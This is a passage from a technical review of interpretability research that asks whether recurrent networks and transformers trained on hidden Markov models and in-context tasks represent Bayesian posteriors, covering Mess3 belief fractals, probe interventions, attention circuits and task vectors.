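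Reward-only training also failed behaviourally on two tasks, the moving tiger with 70% accuracy and the "oracle bandit". In the oracle bandit, one of ten options gives 5 points and the other nine give 1. An eleventh option, the oracle, gives a tenth of the winning option's number, so a reward of 0.3 identifies option 3. An agent chooses six times, and the best plan is to choose the oracle first and the winning option the other five times. The reward-only networks learned to choose the oracle but didn't consistently use the information it gave.

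The behaviour on these two tasks wasn't optimal, so they can't show that optimal behaviour is possible without compact beliefs. Kuo and colleagues suggest that poor representations contributed to the failure on the oracle bandit. That is plausible, but a weak training signal could have caused both the poor representations and the failure. They also report that predictive networks trained on the moving tiger at 70% accuracy scored −15.9 when tested at 80%, compared with −25.6 for the reward-only networks. The reward-only networks were already worse at 70%, so the gap isn't clear evidence that the predictive networks generalise better.

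Kuo and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in representation to predictive learning. Also training the recurrent layer on reward brought no clear further benefit. Removing the penalty on the bottleneck had mixed effects. On the oracle bandit, the error in recovering the Bayesian state from the bottleneck rose from 0.08 to 24.4 hundredths, but on the cart task, the error in recovering the bottleneck from the Bayesian state fell from 13.2 to 3.2. Prediction is probably not the whole explanation, since Mikulik and colleagues trained networks purely to predict on ten of their tasks, and the reverse translation could still fail. A narrow layer isn't enough by itself either, because the networks trained only on reward had one too.

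### Applying the method to transformers

*ATLAS* (2026) has since used translation in both directions outside the study of recurrent networks, to compare automatically discovered models of learning with the systems that generated the data. Its main measure averages the errors in the two directions, which could hide the kind of asymmetry that Mikulik and colleagues found, but the paper also reports the error in each direction separately.

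Transformers are harder to compare in this way because they have no fixed-size memory. Mikulik and colleagues tested similar networks, which had no recurrent state and instead received a window of recent observations. When the window covered the whole episode, these networks performed almost as well as the LSTMs on some tasks, including the three-sided die. If the keys and values that a transformer stores for every earlier token count as its state, that state records the whole sequence. In principle, it can then always be translated into the Bayesian state, but the Bayesian state can never be translated back exactly.

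Using only the vector at the last token doesn't avoid the problem. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with random starting weights and standard training, different prompts almost surely give different last-token vectors. The paper also reports billions of comparisons on six language models, which found no two prompts with the same vector. A transformer will therefore almost certainly have different vectors after heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads, whether or not it has learned that order is irrelevant, so only the size of the difference can be informative. A hand-built transformer can be an exception, because someone chose its weights deliberately.

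The same theorem makes the condition on transitions almost trivial. If the last-token vector identifies the whole prompt, that vector and the next token determine the next vector, but computing the next vector might involve reconstructing the entire prompt. Teoh and colleagues make the condition more meaningful by adding a training objective that requires a small network to predict the next vector.

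Another approach compares contexts that lead to the same state, without using a learned map. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) does this with a test based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, under which the smallest machine for a formal language puts two sequences in the same state exactly when they allow the same continuations. The test measures whether a model treats sequences that reach the same state alike (compression) and whether it distinguishes sequences that reach different states. A transformer trained on championship Othello games scored 0 for compression, as did an untrained one; a perfect model would score 1. This failure is more serious than a failed reverse translation because it appears in the model's outputs.

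Teoh and colleagues applied the compression test to transformers trained on taxi routes in Manhattan. With ordinary training, the transformer's top prediction was always a legal turn, but it gave identical continuations for only 65% of pairs of routes that reached the same place with the same destination. Their extra objective raised this only slightly, to 71%, but made the internal representation much more compact, reducing the effective number of dimensions in the transformer's final vectors from about 160 to 53.

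*Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) studies transformers that write out intermediate steps, which gives them something like a recurrent memory stored in their own text. For two prompts that lead to the same state, it divides the number of MLP neurons active on both by the number active on either. It concludes from this measure and a matching one for different states that the transformers have recovered the underlying state machine. But prompts that lead to the same state may also call for the same next token, so some of the shared neurons could be preparing that token rather than representing the state.

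## Belief states and attention circuits in transformers trained on hidden Markov models

Researchers have looked for the Bayesian posterior in a transformer's residual stream because a transformer has no single memory to compare with a Bayesian predictor's. The most detailed evidence comes from transformers trained on Mess3, a hidden Markov model whose posterior can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Researchers have recovered this posterior from the transformers using linear probes. In single-layer transformers, they have also worked out how attention approximates it, and the method differs from Bayes' rule.

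### The Mess3 process

Mess3 has three hidden states and three tokens, 0, 1 and 2. At each step, the process moves to each of the other two states with probability x or stays where it is with probability 1 − 2x, and then emits a token. The most likely token is 0 in state one, 1 in state two and 2 in state three. Each state emits its most likely token with probability α and each of the other two with probability (1 − α)/2.

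An observer who sees only the tokens begins with a belief of 1/3 in each state. If η is the row of three probabilities and token z arrives, the new belief is

η′ = ηT⁽ᶻ⁾ / (ηT⁽ᶻ⁾**1**).

The matrix T⁽ᶻ⁾ contains the probability of moving from each state to each other state while emitting z. Multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the three results, and dividing by that total makes the new probabilities sum to one.

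This is the forward algorithm in matrix form. In Mess3, allowing for a possible move changes a belief of p in a state to x + (1 − 3x)p, and the observer then weights the beliefs by the emission probabilities as before. Take x = 0.15 and α = 0.6. After one 0, the belief in state one is 0.6. Before the second token it falls to 0.15 + 0.55 × 0.6 = 0.48, and if that token is also 0, it rises to

0.48 × 0.6 / (0.48 × 0.6 + 0.52 × 0.2) = 0.735.

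A third 0 brings it to 0.788. However many 0s follow, it can't exceed 9/11, or about 0.818, because there is always a chance that the process has just moved.

Three probabilities that sum to one define a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Each token maps the triangle of possible beliefs to a smaller, distorted triangle nearer one corner. Repeating this nests copies inside copies, so the beliefs an observer can reach form a fractal.

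### The fractal in the residual stream

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on Mess3 with x = 0.05 and α = 0.85. Its residual stream had 64 dimensions and its context window held ten tokens. They ran every possible input through the trained network, recorded the final residual stream, and calculated the exact belief for each input. They then fitted a linear probe by least squares, choosing the matrix W and vector c that brought Wa + c closest to the belief, where a is the activation. The probe's outputs reproduced the fractal in fine detail, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

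Shai and colleagues ran three controls to test whether a probe with 64 inputs could produce any picture. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and the probe's error fell along with the prediction loss. A probe fitted on 20% of the model's inputs did about as well on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the model's inputs, the best-fitting probe put every point near the centre of the triangle.

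The controls establish that the information is there and that training makes it easier to read. For Mess3, though, much of this follows from good prediction alone. With these parameters, if p is the belief in state one, the probability that the next token is 0 is 0.114 + 0.659p. Inverting this formula recovers the belief from the network's output, so a network that predicts Mess3 well carries the posterior in its final layer, whatever its mechanism. The probe also shows that the belief is available in a form that is linear in the token probabilities, even though the output layer needs their logarithms.

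A second, harder test used a process that repeatedly emits two random bits and then their exclusive-or. The observer doesn't know where in the cycle the sequence starts. There are 36 possible belief states, and many of them give the same prediction for the next bit. For example, an observer who knows nothing and one who is certain that a random bit comes next both assign probability 1/2 to the next bit being 0.

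Shai and colleagues found that distances between belief states in the transformer closely matched distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95), but matched distances between next-bit predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The network had evidently kept distinctions that weren't needed for its current prediction, although optimal prediction doesn't require this at every position.

The probe failed on each individual layer of this second transformer and succeeded only when Shai and colleagues concatenated the activations of all the layers. This result is good evidence for the informational claim, but it fits poorly with the representational claim. Each attention head or MLP layer reads the residual stream at only one layer, so no component can read the concatenated vector.

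### Longer training, several processes and natural text

In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 transformers on Mess3 for ten times as many steps as Shai and colleagues. The excess prediction loss and the probe's error both kept falling, roughly as power laws. He then trained one transformer ten times longer still. Somewhere between 10 million and 100 million steps, its probe error stopped falling, rose again and began to level off.

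Farrugia-Roberts suggests that a finite transformer can't express the exact posterior, so training moves it to a nearby representation, passing close to the exact posterior on the way. A simple mathematical version of this explanation produces a curve of roughly the right shape but doesn't fit the measurements in detail. The explanation is tentative because the evidence comes from only one run. If it is right, the posterior closely approximates what the network represents, but more training doesn't always bring the two closer.

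In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) studied how a network represents several posteriors at once. They ran three Mess3 processes and two others in parallel and gave each combination of outputs its own token. The transformer was trained on the resulting 432 tokens, with no indication that five processes generated them. A belief over all joint states has 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need only ten and lose no information when the processes are independent. In the trained network, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance, whereas the joint belief would have needed 135. Each process had its own subspace, and the subspaces were nearly orthogonal.

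The posterior is the same in both formats, so the Bayesian description doesn't determine which one a network will use. The output layer may favour separate beliefs because, when the processes are independent, the log-probability of a combined token is the sum of five terms, which a final matrix can easily add. But the transformers also favoured separate beliefs early in training when the researchers replaced some tokens with random ones. This replacement makes the beliefs about different processes depend on each other, so separate beliefs lose information. The transformers still settled on about ten dimensions within hundreds of training steps, and only later expanded to recover the lost information.

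The two additional processes in that experiment also have latent states that need not be probabilities. Simplex (2025), the research organisation where several of these researchers work, reports that networks learn "quantum and post-quantum" representations when these are the smallest way to model the data. Many different hidden Markov models can generate the same sequences, so the data don't determine which hidden states the network's beliefs are about. Shai and colleagues expect networks to use the smallest description of the data, which needn't be the one the experimenters wrote down.

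In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) looked for belief states in text closer to ordinary language. He had Gemma-2-2B write 400,000 short documents, and at every token he pushed its activations along one of eight unrelated directions. The active direction usually stayed the same from one token to the next but occasionally moved to a neighbour on a ring. Since he controlled the process, he could calculate the exact posterior over the eight directions at each token. He then trained a new transformer on the documents alone.

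A linear probe on the new transformer explained about half the variance in the posterior (R² = 0.49). The probe identified the active direction correctly 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the ideal observer. For a control model trained on text in which the active direction could jump to any of the other seven, R² was 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the explained variance therefore comes from recognising a direction by its effect on recent words. Only the remaining 0.08 comes from information about how the hidden state moves, which a model needs in order to represent a belief about this particular process rather than just classify recent text well.

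### What a successful probe leaves open

Shai and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested whether the network uses the belief states for Bayesian updating. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested whether the same Mess3 network uses the beliefs that a probe reads from its activations. They calculated the smallest change in activations that would make the probe report a chosen new belief, made that change, and checked whether the network's prediction moved to the one the new belief implied.

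Interventions using an ordinary least-squares probe hardly changed the model's predictions. A probe fitted by ridge regression, which penalises large weights, decoded the belief less accurately but controlled the predictions far better. Emneby and colleagues also used distributed alignment search, which selects directions by the effects of changing them, regardless of how well they decode the belief.

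| Method | Error in decoding the belief | Error in the prediction after intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Least-squares probe | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
| Ridge probe | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Distributed alignment search | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

Both errors are mean squared errors. The least-squares probe decoded best but was useless for intervention. Testing on held-out data didn't reveal this problem, because the least-squares probe's error on unseen sequences was also about a tenth of the ridge probe's.

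The explanation lies in how regression assigns weights. Along each principal direction of the activations, a probe fitted to n examples has the weight

w = cov / (var + λ/n),

where cov is the direction's covariance with the belief, var is its variance and λ is the ridge penalty, which is zero for least squares. Suppose one direction has variance 4 and covariance 0.8, and another has variance 0.000001 and covariance 0.00001. Least squares gives them weights of 0.2 and 10. The second direction contributes very little to the probe's readings because the activations barely vary along it. But the smallest change that raises the reading by 0.1 lies almost entirely in that second direction, and it moves the first by only 0.0002. With λ/n = 0.01, the second weight drops to 0.001 and the first stays near 0.2.

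In the Mess3 network, one direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ held 92% of the least-squares probe's squared weight. The failed intervention therefore shows that the probe's weights were a poor guide to where the network represents its belief states. It is no evidence that the network doesn't use them, and the ridge result suggests that the output does depend on a belief-like plane. Emneby and colleagues did choose the ridge penalty that gave the best intervention results, but they chose it from about a dozen probes, each fitted for decoding alone.

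This test is also limited because it changed activations at the final layer normalisation, after which only the matrix that computes next-token scores remains. The result supports the claim that the output depends on the belief state, but it can't show that the network uses one belief state to compute the next.

As with the recurrent networks, training may not be needed to make a belief decodable. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained two-layer transformers on hidden Markov models with four states and six symbols. Each symbol gave a strong hint about the state in the easy version and a weaker one in the medium and hard versions. Linear probes on the trained transformers explained 93%, 85% and 78% of the variance in the exact belief, respectively. But probes on an untrained transformer did about as well in all three versions, and a linear map from the last four tokens did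 slightly better in the easy version and much better in the other two.

The hard version is a weak test of what training adds. Abdullah X stopped training once a model's loss was within 0.02 nats of the Bayesian optimum. The emission probabilities imply that even perfect knowledge of the hidden state would lower the average loss by only about 0.019 nats, so a model that ignored the context would have met this criterion. Context matters more in the easy and medium versions, where the comparison gives good reason for caution. It doesn't contradict Shai and colleagues, who saw their probe's error fall during training on a process with a longer memory.

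Abdullah X also swapped activations between contexts. In the easy version, swapping in an activation from a different cluster changed the prediction by 0.24 nats on average, while swapping in one from the same cluster changed it by 0.01. Abdullah X appears to have made the swaps at the output of the last layer, where they replace one context's prediction with another's. If so, the result shows that contexts in the same cluster have similar predictions, but again does not test the updating.

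A linear map from the last four tokens is a weighted sum with one term per token, and an attention head can compute such a sum. The map's success means that this kind of sum can come close to the posterior.

### How one attention layer approximates the update

The exact Bayesian update computes each belief from the previous one. In a single-layer transformer, no position can use a belief computed at another, so the network must compute each belief from the whole context. Piotrowski and colleagues worked out what a Bayesian calculation would look like under this restriction and compared it with trained single-layer networks.

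An attention head adds up one vector per past token, and each vector depends only on the token at that position. So Piotrowski and colleagues replaced the exact posterior with a sum in which every token makes its own correction to the starting belief π:

r = π + Σₛ [P(S_d | zₛ) − π].

Here S_d is the hidden state at the current position d, and zₛ is the token at position s. The expression in brackets is how much zₛ would change the observer's belief about S_d if the observer had seen no other tokens.

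For Mess3 with x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, a 0 that has just arrived raises the belief in state one from 0.333 to 0.6, a correction of 0.267, and lowers the belief in each of the other two states by 0.133. At every later step the hidden state may change, which multiplies the correction by 1 − 3x, or 0.55. A token n steps back therefore counts (1 − 3x)ⁿ times as much as the current one. After two 0s, the sum for state one is 0.333 + 0.267 × (1 + 0.55) = 0.747.

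| Tokens seen | Exact belief in state one | Additive value for state one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 0, 0 | 0.735 | 0.747 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.788 | 0.827 |
| An endless run of 0s | 0.818 | 0.926 |

The sum overshoots because it counts the same evidence more than once. After one 0, a second 0 is less surprising and should move the belief less, but the sum gives it the full correction. (Piotrowski and colleagues also write the formula with a differently normalised matrix, which shrinks every correction here by a factor of 0.71. They compare shapes through a linear map, so the overall scale doesn't affect the match.)

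In single-layer networks trained on Mess3 with various values of x and α, the residual stream activations between the attention and MLP layers formed a fractal when plotted along their main directions of variation. This fractal was different from the one formed by the true beliefs. It closely matched the additive formula when α was between 0.2 and 0.6, and the match got gradually worse outside that range. After the MLP layer, the activations matched the true belief fractal.

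Piotrowski and colleagues don't explain the limits of this range, but they may reflect where the additive formula is accurate. When α is 1/3, every state emits all three tokens equally often, so the tokens carry no information. Close to that value, each token moves the belief only slightly, and the additive formula is the first-order approximation to Bayes' rule. The approximation worsens as the tokens become more informative. At the values that Shai and colleagues used, x = 0.05 and α = 0.85, the formula gives state one a value of 1.29 after two 0s in a row, which can't be a probability. A linear map could shrink the whole set of points back into the triangle, but the later layers would have much more to correct.

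The MLP layer transforms the additive fractal into the true one. Piotrowski and colleagues describe this as a continuous warping that stretches some regions and compresses others, but they don't identify the function it computes. The function must do more than rescale, because it sometimes has to change which state ranks higher. After the tokens 1, 1, 1, 0, the additive values are 0.464 for state one and 0.472 for state two, while the exact beliefs are 0.441 and 0.412.

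This would be hard to detect from the outputs. After three 0s, the next token has a 0.433 probability of being 0 under the exact belief and 0.442 under the additive value. A network that skipped the MLP's correction and used the additive value would lose only about 0.00015 nats in this context. Its predictions would match the exact ones almost perfectly, even though the activations clearly show that attention has computed something other than the posterior.

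### Attention weights, value vectors and the second head

The additive formula predicts that the attention weight from a position to an earlier token is multiplied by 1 − 3x for each step between them, whatever the tokens are. In a network trained with x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, the attention weights fell off in this way and depended very little on which tokens were present.

The value vectors for every occurrence of a token should point in the same direction, towards the corner of the triangle for the state most likely to emit that token. Piotrowski and colleagues found three clusters of value vectors arranged in this way. Since a token's contribution is its attention weight times its value vector, positions that receive more attention should have shorter value vectors. The second position attended unusually strongly to the first, whose value vector was correspondingly short.

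Attention weights must sum to one, unlike the weights in the formula, so the current token takes the weight left over from the earlier tokens. Suppose a head gives the three previous tokens weights of 0.4, 0.22 and 0.121, each 0.55 times the one before. The current token gets the remaining 0.259. To give the immediately preceding token its correct weight of 0.55, the value vectors must be 0.55/0.4 = 1.375 times as long as a full correction. The head then supplies 0.259 × 1.375 = 0.36 of the current token's correction, and the token's own embedding, already in the residual stream, has to supply the other 0.64.

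The predictions partly failed on this last part. The embeddings were parallel to the value vectors, as predicted, but had the opposite sign at the first two positions. Piotrowski and colleagues don't know why. One possible reason is that the formula requires the embedding's contribution to vary by position, while a standard transformer adds the same token vector wherever the token occurs.

If x is greater than 1/3, the process changes state often and 1 − 3x is negative. When x = 0.5, for example, the process never stays in the same state, so evidence that it was in state one a moment ago is evidence against state one now. The contributions of successive tokens, from the current one backwards, should be 1, −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 and so on. Attention weights can't be negative. A single head's value vectors could point away from the favoured states, but the head would then count every past token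 negatively, including those that should count positively.

One head can handle the tokens that count positively and another those that count negatively. Piotrowski and colleagues found that when x was 0.5, single-head networks learned a distorted version of the belief geometry and predicted less well. Networks with two heads recovered the undistorted geometry. The two heads' value vectors pointed in opposite directions, and their attention patterns combined to give the alternating signs.

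Piotrowski and colleagues extended the analysis to networks with several layers in the conference version of the paper. The first attention layer again makes the additive update, and later layers refine it.

### Two readings of the circuit

Piotrowski and colleagues present their result as a success for the theory of optimal prediction. They started from the exact posterior, changed only what attention required, and derived a decay rate, the directions of the value vectors and the number of heads. They should not have been able to derive this much if a computational description left the mechanism unconstrained. Zednik and Jäkel expect a Bayesian description to provide this kind of guidance, and here the known architecture helped narrow the search.

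Not all of these were predicted in advance, however. Piotrowski and colleagues adopted the additive formula partly because they had observed that attention decayed at about 1 − 3x per step. The need for a second head is better evidence, because it follows from the sign of 1 − 3x and the networks could easily have behaved differently.

The formula can also be derived without starting from Bayesian inference. In Mess3, the correlation between two tokens n steps apart is proportional to (1 − 3x)ⁿ. Without knowing about hidden states, one could count how often each token follows each other token at each distance, add up the resulting corrections, and arrive at the same attention pattern. The two derivations must agree because the belief and the next-token probabilities are linear functions of each other in this process.

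Restricting the computation to a weighted sum of past tokens does not determine the weights either. The best weighted sum would account for the overlap between the tokens' evidence and discount older tokens faster, by a factor of about 0.47 per step instead of 0.55 when x = 0.15 and α = 0.6. The trained network's attention closely followed the 0.55 pattern. A network with an MLP layer after its attention layer does not need the best sum, since the MLP can correct a worse one. But someone who knew only the posterior and the architecture could reasonably have predicted either value.

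On the other reading, the important finding is that the intermediate step doesn't apply Bayes' rule. The attention head adds corrections without rescaling them to account for the other tokens, and it has no previous belief to update. Each correction is the result of a small Bayesian calculation for one token, but training computed it and stored it in the weights, much as the formula (k + 1)/(n + 2) already includes the averaging over possible coin biases.

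If a hidden cause never changes and the observations are independent given that cause, adding log-odds is exactly Bayes' rule, so a head that summed evidence as log-odds could support the algorithmic claim. But in Mess3 the head adds shifts in probability rather than log-odds, and the hidden state keeps changing.

The two readings are compatible, and the second settles the claim about which algorithm these networks use. The networks compute a close approximation to the posterior and use it to produce their output, but they don't compute it by updating an earlier posterior. The Bayesian description still helped in finding the circuit, though only when combined with facts about attention and for a process in which single tokens are informative.

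The exclusive-or process shows why that last condition matters. In this process, a single earlier bit on its own gives no information about the current hidden state, so every correction from an earlier token is zero and attention contributes nothing under the additive formula. Yet the prediction depends on combining two earlier bits, and Shai and colleagues found the belief states in a transformer trained on this process. That transformer must use some other method, which can't be determined from the posterior alone.

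Optimal prediction also does not determine what a network will do with sequences it has never seen. For a task in which an ideal learner needs to track only the log-odds of a hidden cause, *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) therefore bases its hypothesis about held-out sequences on the transformer's architecture. An account of the circuit can help predict what happens on such sequences. If a head applies a fixed correction to each token that depends only on the token's distance, it will apply the same correction in a new sequence, so the additive formula predicts the activations after attention even for combinations of tokens that never occurred in training.

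## Task vectors in transformers whose true posterior is known

In most in-context learning, the latent task stays the same throughout the prompt, so the posterior is over possible tasks rather than over the current value of a changing hidden state, as in Mess3. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from a few known tasks and compared the activations with the exact posterior over those tasks. In the middle layers, the activations were close to a weighted average of one vector per task, with weights close to the posterior probabilities. When the researchers changed these averaging weights, the predictions changed to match. On tasks absent from training, the networks relied on other directions, which held running statistics of the context.

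### Four kinds of sequence

Yan and colleagues generated each sequence from a latent task in a fixed training set. In the dice experiment, each task is a six-sided die with its own probabilities, and the sequence is a series of rolls. In the regression experiment, each task is a set of six weights, and the network sees inputs paired with noisy outputs. In the third experiment, each task is a Markov chain, a table of the probabilities that one of six symbols follows another. In the fourth, each task is a balanced string of ten opening and ten closing brackets, which appear in order in the sequence with random digits scattered among them.

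The regression network had sixteen layers and the others had six. All had 128-dimensional activations. In the main tests on the first three kinds of sequence, the training set contained three equally likely tasks.

### From class means to posterior weights

Task vectors are activation-space vectors that make a model do a particular task, and researchers first extracted them from pretrained language models. Yan and colleagues define them exactly, as centred class means:

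θ_k = lim_{t→∞} ( E[h_t | task k] − E[h_t] ),

where h_t is the residual stream at position t after a chosen layer. In practice, they averaged over 1,024 sequences per task and 15 to 30 late positions. The three vectors sum to zero, so they form the corners of a triangle centred on the average activation.

They then tested four properties. In a long context, the task and the current token should together determine the activation, and their contributions should simply add. In shorter contexts, the activation should be a mixture,

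h_t ≈ μ_t + Σ_k β_{t,k} θ_k + ν(s_t),

where μ_t is the average activation at position t, ν(s_t) is a vector for the current token, and the weights β are non-negative and sum to one. The fourth property, posterior alignment, is that β_{t,k} approximates the posterior probability of task k.

Suppose three dice show a six with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. After one six, the posterior probabilities are 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125, and after two they are 0.833, 0.133 and 0.033. Under posterior alignment, the activation starts at the centre of the triangle and moves towards the first corner, and its weights on the three corners exactly match these probabilities.

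### How well the mixture fits

The table gives results at the end of the sequence, where the context is longest. "Unexplained" is the share of the variance in activations that the task and current token do not explain. "Interaction" is the share of the explained variance that comes from particular combinations of task and token.

| Layer | Dice, unexplained | Markov chains, unexplained | Dice, interaction | Markov chains, interaction |
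|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 3.7% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |
| 2 | 2.1% | 7.1% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 42.0% |
| 6 | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 51.2% |

The low unexplained variance in the first two layers is weak evidence of task inference, because the current token explains most of the variance there. For Markov chains, the task's contribution was negligible in those layers and peaked in the third and fourth.

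In the last two layers of the Markov network, interaction was high and the mixture formula explained only 60% and 52% of the variance. Yan and colleagues found that the network's output scores accounted for the excess, and concluded that it reflects the coming prediction rather than a genuine interaction between task and token. But for a Markov chain, the prediction is itself an interaction between task and token, since the next symbol's probabilities depend on both the chain and the last symbol. A die's next roll doesn't depend on its last one, and the dice network showed almost no interaction in any layer.

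Posterior alignment was strong in the middle layers. In the fourth layer of the Markov network, the weights explained 98% of the variance in the true posterior on held-out data, and the largest weight always belonged to the most probable task. Random vectors of the same length explained 16%. Yan and colleagues also recovered the corners by clustering the activations without task labels, and the alignment was just as good.

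This is better evidence than a successful probe, because a probe is fitted to the posterior. The task vectors are averages over long sequences, and both they and the weights are computed without using the exact posterior. The task vectors also lie along directions in which the activations vary a lot, unlike the main direction of the least-squares probe that failed in the Mess3 interventions.

For dice and Markov chains, though, an accurate prediction already determines the posterior, as it does in Mess3. Three six-sided dice will almost always give a different prediction for every set of weights. Regression is a stricter test because a single predicted number can't determine two independent weights, and the weights tracked the posterior closely there too.

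### Replacing the weights

To test whether the networks use the weights, Yan and colleagues replaced the part of the activation that lay in the plane of the triangle with a random mixture of task vectors at each position. They left everything else unchanged, ran the remaining layers, and compared the output with the prediction that the new mixture implied. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence from that prediction fell from 0.11 to 0.03 for dice and from 0.23 to 0.06 for Markov chains. In regression, the typical error fell from 2.8 to 1.1.

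A control on the Markov network tested whether any vectors in the same plane would do.

| Vectors used in the Markov network | Divergence from the target prediction |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.233 |
| Correct task vectors | 0.062 |
| Correct vectors, but only the likeliest task | 0.092 |
| Triangle rotated by 30° | 0.075 |
| Triangle rotated by 60° | 0.112 |
| Two corners swapped | 0.143 |
| All three corners assigned to the wrong task | 0.198 |

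Even the wrong assignments did better than no intervention. Late in a sequence, the network assigns nearly all its probability to one task, whereas a random target is usually a mixture of tasks, so almost any mixture would probably bring the output closer to the target. The baseline of 0.233 is therefore easy to beat. Random rotations of the triangle are a fairer comparison. They averaged 0.143, and the correct vectors reduced this by more than half.

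The Markov intervention took place after the fourth of six layers. The last two layers still had to combine the new weights with the current symbol to make a prediction, and they did so fairly accurately. In the Mess3 experiment by Emneby and colleagues, only the final matrix came after the intervention. The Markov results therefore support the representational claim more strongly, since the later layers evidently use the weights as something like a posterior.

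### From weights to a prediction, and from context to weights

Yan and colleagues also prove that two further transformer blocks would be enough to turn such a mixture into the posterior predictive. The first block's MLP has one hidden unit for each pair of a task i and a symbol j, with the output

max(0, β_i + [1 if j is the current symbol, otherwise 0] − 1).

If the first task has a weight of 0.625, its unit for the current symbol outputs 0.625 and its other units output zero. Each active unit then adds its task's next-symbol probabilities, multiplied by its output. With three tasks and six symbols, 18 units compute the weighted average. The second block takes approximate logarithms of this average, which the final softmax turns back into probabilities.

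This would implement the averaging half of the algorithmic claim almost literally. But the theorem only shows that suitable weights exist. It omits layer normalisation and lets the designer choose the output matrix. Yan and colleagues didn't look for such units in the trained networks.

How the networks compute the task weights in the first place is even less clear. For dice with equal priors, if n_a is the number of times face a has come up and p_{k,a} is its probability on die k, then

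log β_k = Σ_a n_a log p_{k,a} + constant.

A network could apply Bayes' rule to all the rolls at once by storing log p_{k,a} in its value vectors, adding up the evidence for each die, and then exponentiating and normalising. It could also count the faces and use an MLP that has learned to map counts directly to weights, without representing likelihoods. Both methods produce the same triangle, and intervening on the finished weights cannot distinguish them.

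*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that task vectors in language models are linear combinations of the examples in the prompt. A plain average of the examples couldn't produce the weights found here, because the network also has to use the amount of evidence. In the three-dice example, the average is the same after one six as after two, but the posterior probability of the first die rises from 0.625 to 0.833.

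Changing the weights at a single position could narrow down the options. The weights at later positions should also change if later beliefs build on earlier ones, but not if each position pools the raw evidence from scratch. Yan and colleagues changed the weights at every position, so their results don't distinguish these cases.

### A second mode for unfamiliar tasks

To study unfamiliar tasks, Yan and colleagues changed the training mixture so that three common tasks made up 90% of the sequences and up to 1,024 rare tasks shared the other 10%. They tested the networks on new tasks from the same continuous distribution, such as dice with probabilities the networks had never seen. With enough rare tasks in training, the networks' predictions were closer to a rule based on context statistics than to the posterior predictive over the training tasks.

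These predictions couldn't all come from the triangle, because a new die has five independent probabilities and the triangle has only two dimensions. Yan and colleagues prove more generally that if small changes in the activation cause only small changes in the prediction, a network that predicts well on a sufficiently varied family of new tasks must have activations some distance outside the task-vector plane. The theorem doesn't determine the direction in which they lie.

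In practice, the activations for new tasks moved into directions nearly perpendicular to the plane. Yan and colleagues subtracted each of the two sets of directions from the activations separately. The table shows how much of the benefit of context each subtraction removed.

| | Task-vector plane, common tasks | Task-vector plane, new tasks | Other directions, common tasks | Other directions, new tasks |
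|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

This is a double dissociation, because each intervention harmed one kind of task and largely spared the other. Subtracting the same number of random directions had an effect of only 2% to 3%.

The effect sizes need careful interpretation because Yan and colleagues subtracted between 1.5 and 2.5 times the relevant component. If a network is certain of the first task, removing the component once would return the weights to one third each. Subtracting it 2.5 times gives weights of about −0.67, 0.83 and 0.83, which favor the wrong tasks. This can explain why the loss of benefit exceeds 100%. In a related Markov network, projecting out the single most damaging direction once produced the same pattern but a much smaller effect, raising the loss by 0.031 nats on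 new tasks and 0.003 on familiar ones.

The search for the second set of directions also excluded the task-vector plane, so this test was guaranteed to find them orthogonal. A separate search without that restriction gives better evidence. Early in the training of a Markov network, 8% to 14% of the directions that mattered for new tasks lay in the plane. By the end, training had separated the two in the middle layers, where the overlap was about 1%, the same as for two random directions in 128 dimensions.

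The separation is only partial. The transition frequencies of a new Markov chain explained 49% of the variation in where the network's activations fell within the plane. The network seems to represent which familiar tasks the new one resembles, although its predictions depend mostly on directions outside the plane.

In the dice network, those directions increasingly tracked how often each face had come up, with the share of variance explained rising from 35% in the first layer to 88% in the last. In the last two layers of the Markov network, they mainly tracked how often each symbol had followed the current one. In regression, they tracked the predicted output rather than the estimated weights. But the search there allowed only two directions, which couldn't have held six weights, so the network may store the weights elsewhere.

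### Whether the second mode is Bayesian

Yan and colleagues define the second mode by an exact posterior predictive, but with a continuous prior over all possible tasks. For a six-sided die with a uniform prior, the probability of face a after t rolls is

(n_a + 1) / (t + 6).

This is the same counter machine as the coin's, but with six counters. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* likewise treats both the memorising and the generalising predictor as Bayesian, and argues that we should ask under what assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian. Its model has three fitted parameters and does not use the network's weights. It explained 97% of the variance in transformers' predictions on regression tasks, which is impressive, but only as a description of behaviour.

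As with the coin's counters, the second mode could satisfy the representational claim, but counting faces and adding one doesn't satisfy the algorithmic claim. Here, the Bayesian description adds little to "the network counts" beyond how much to add to the counts.

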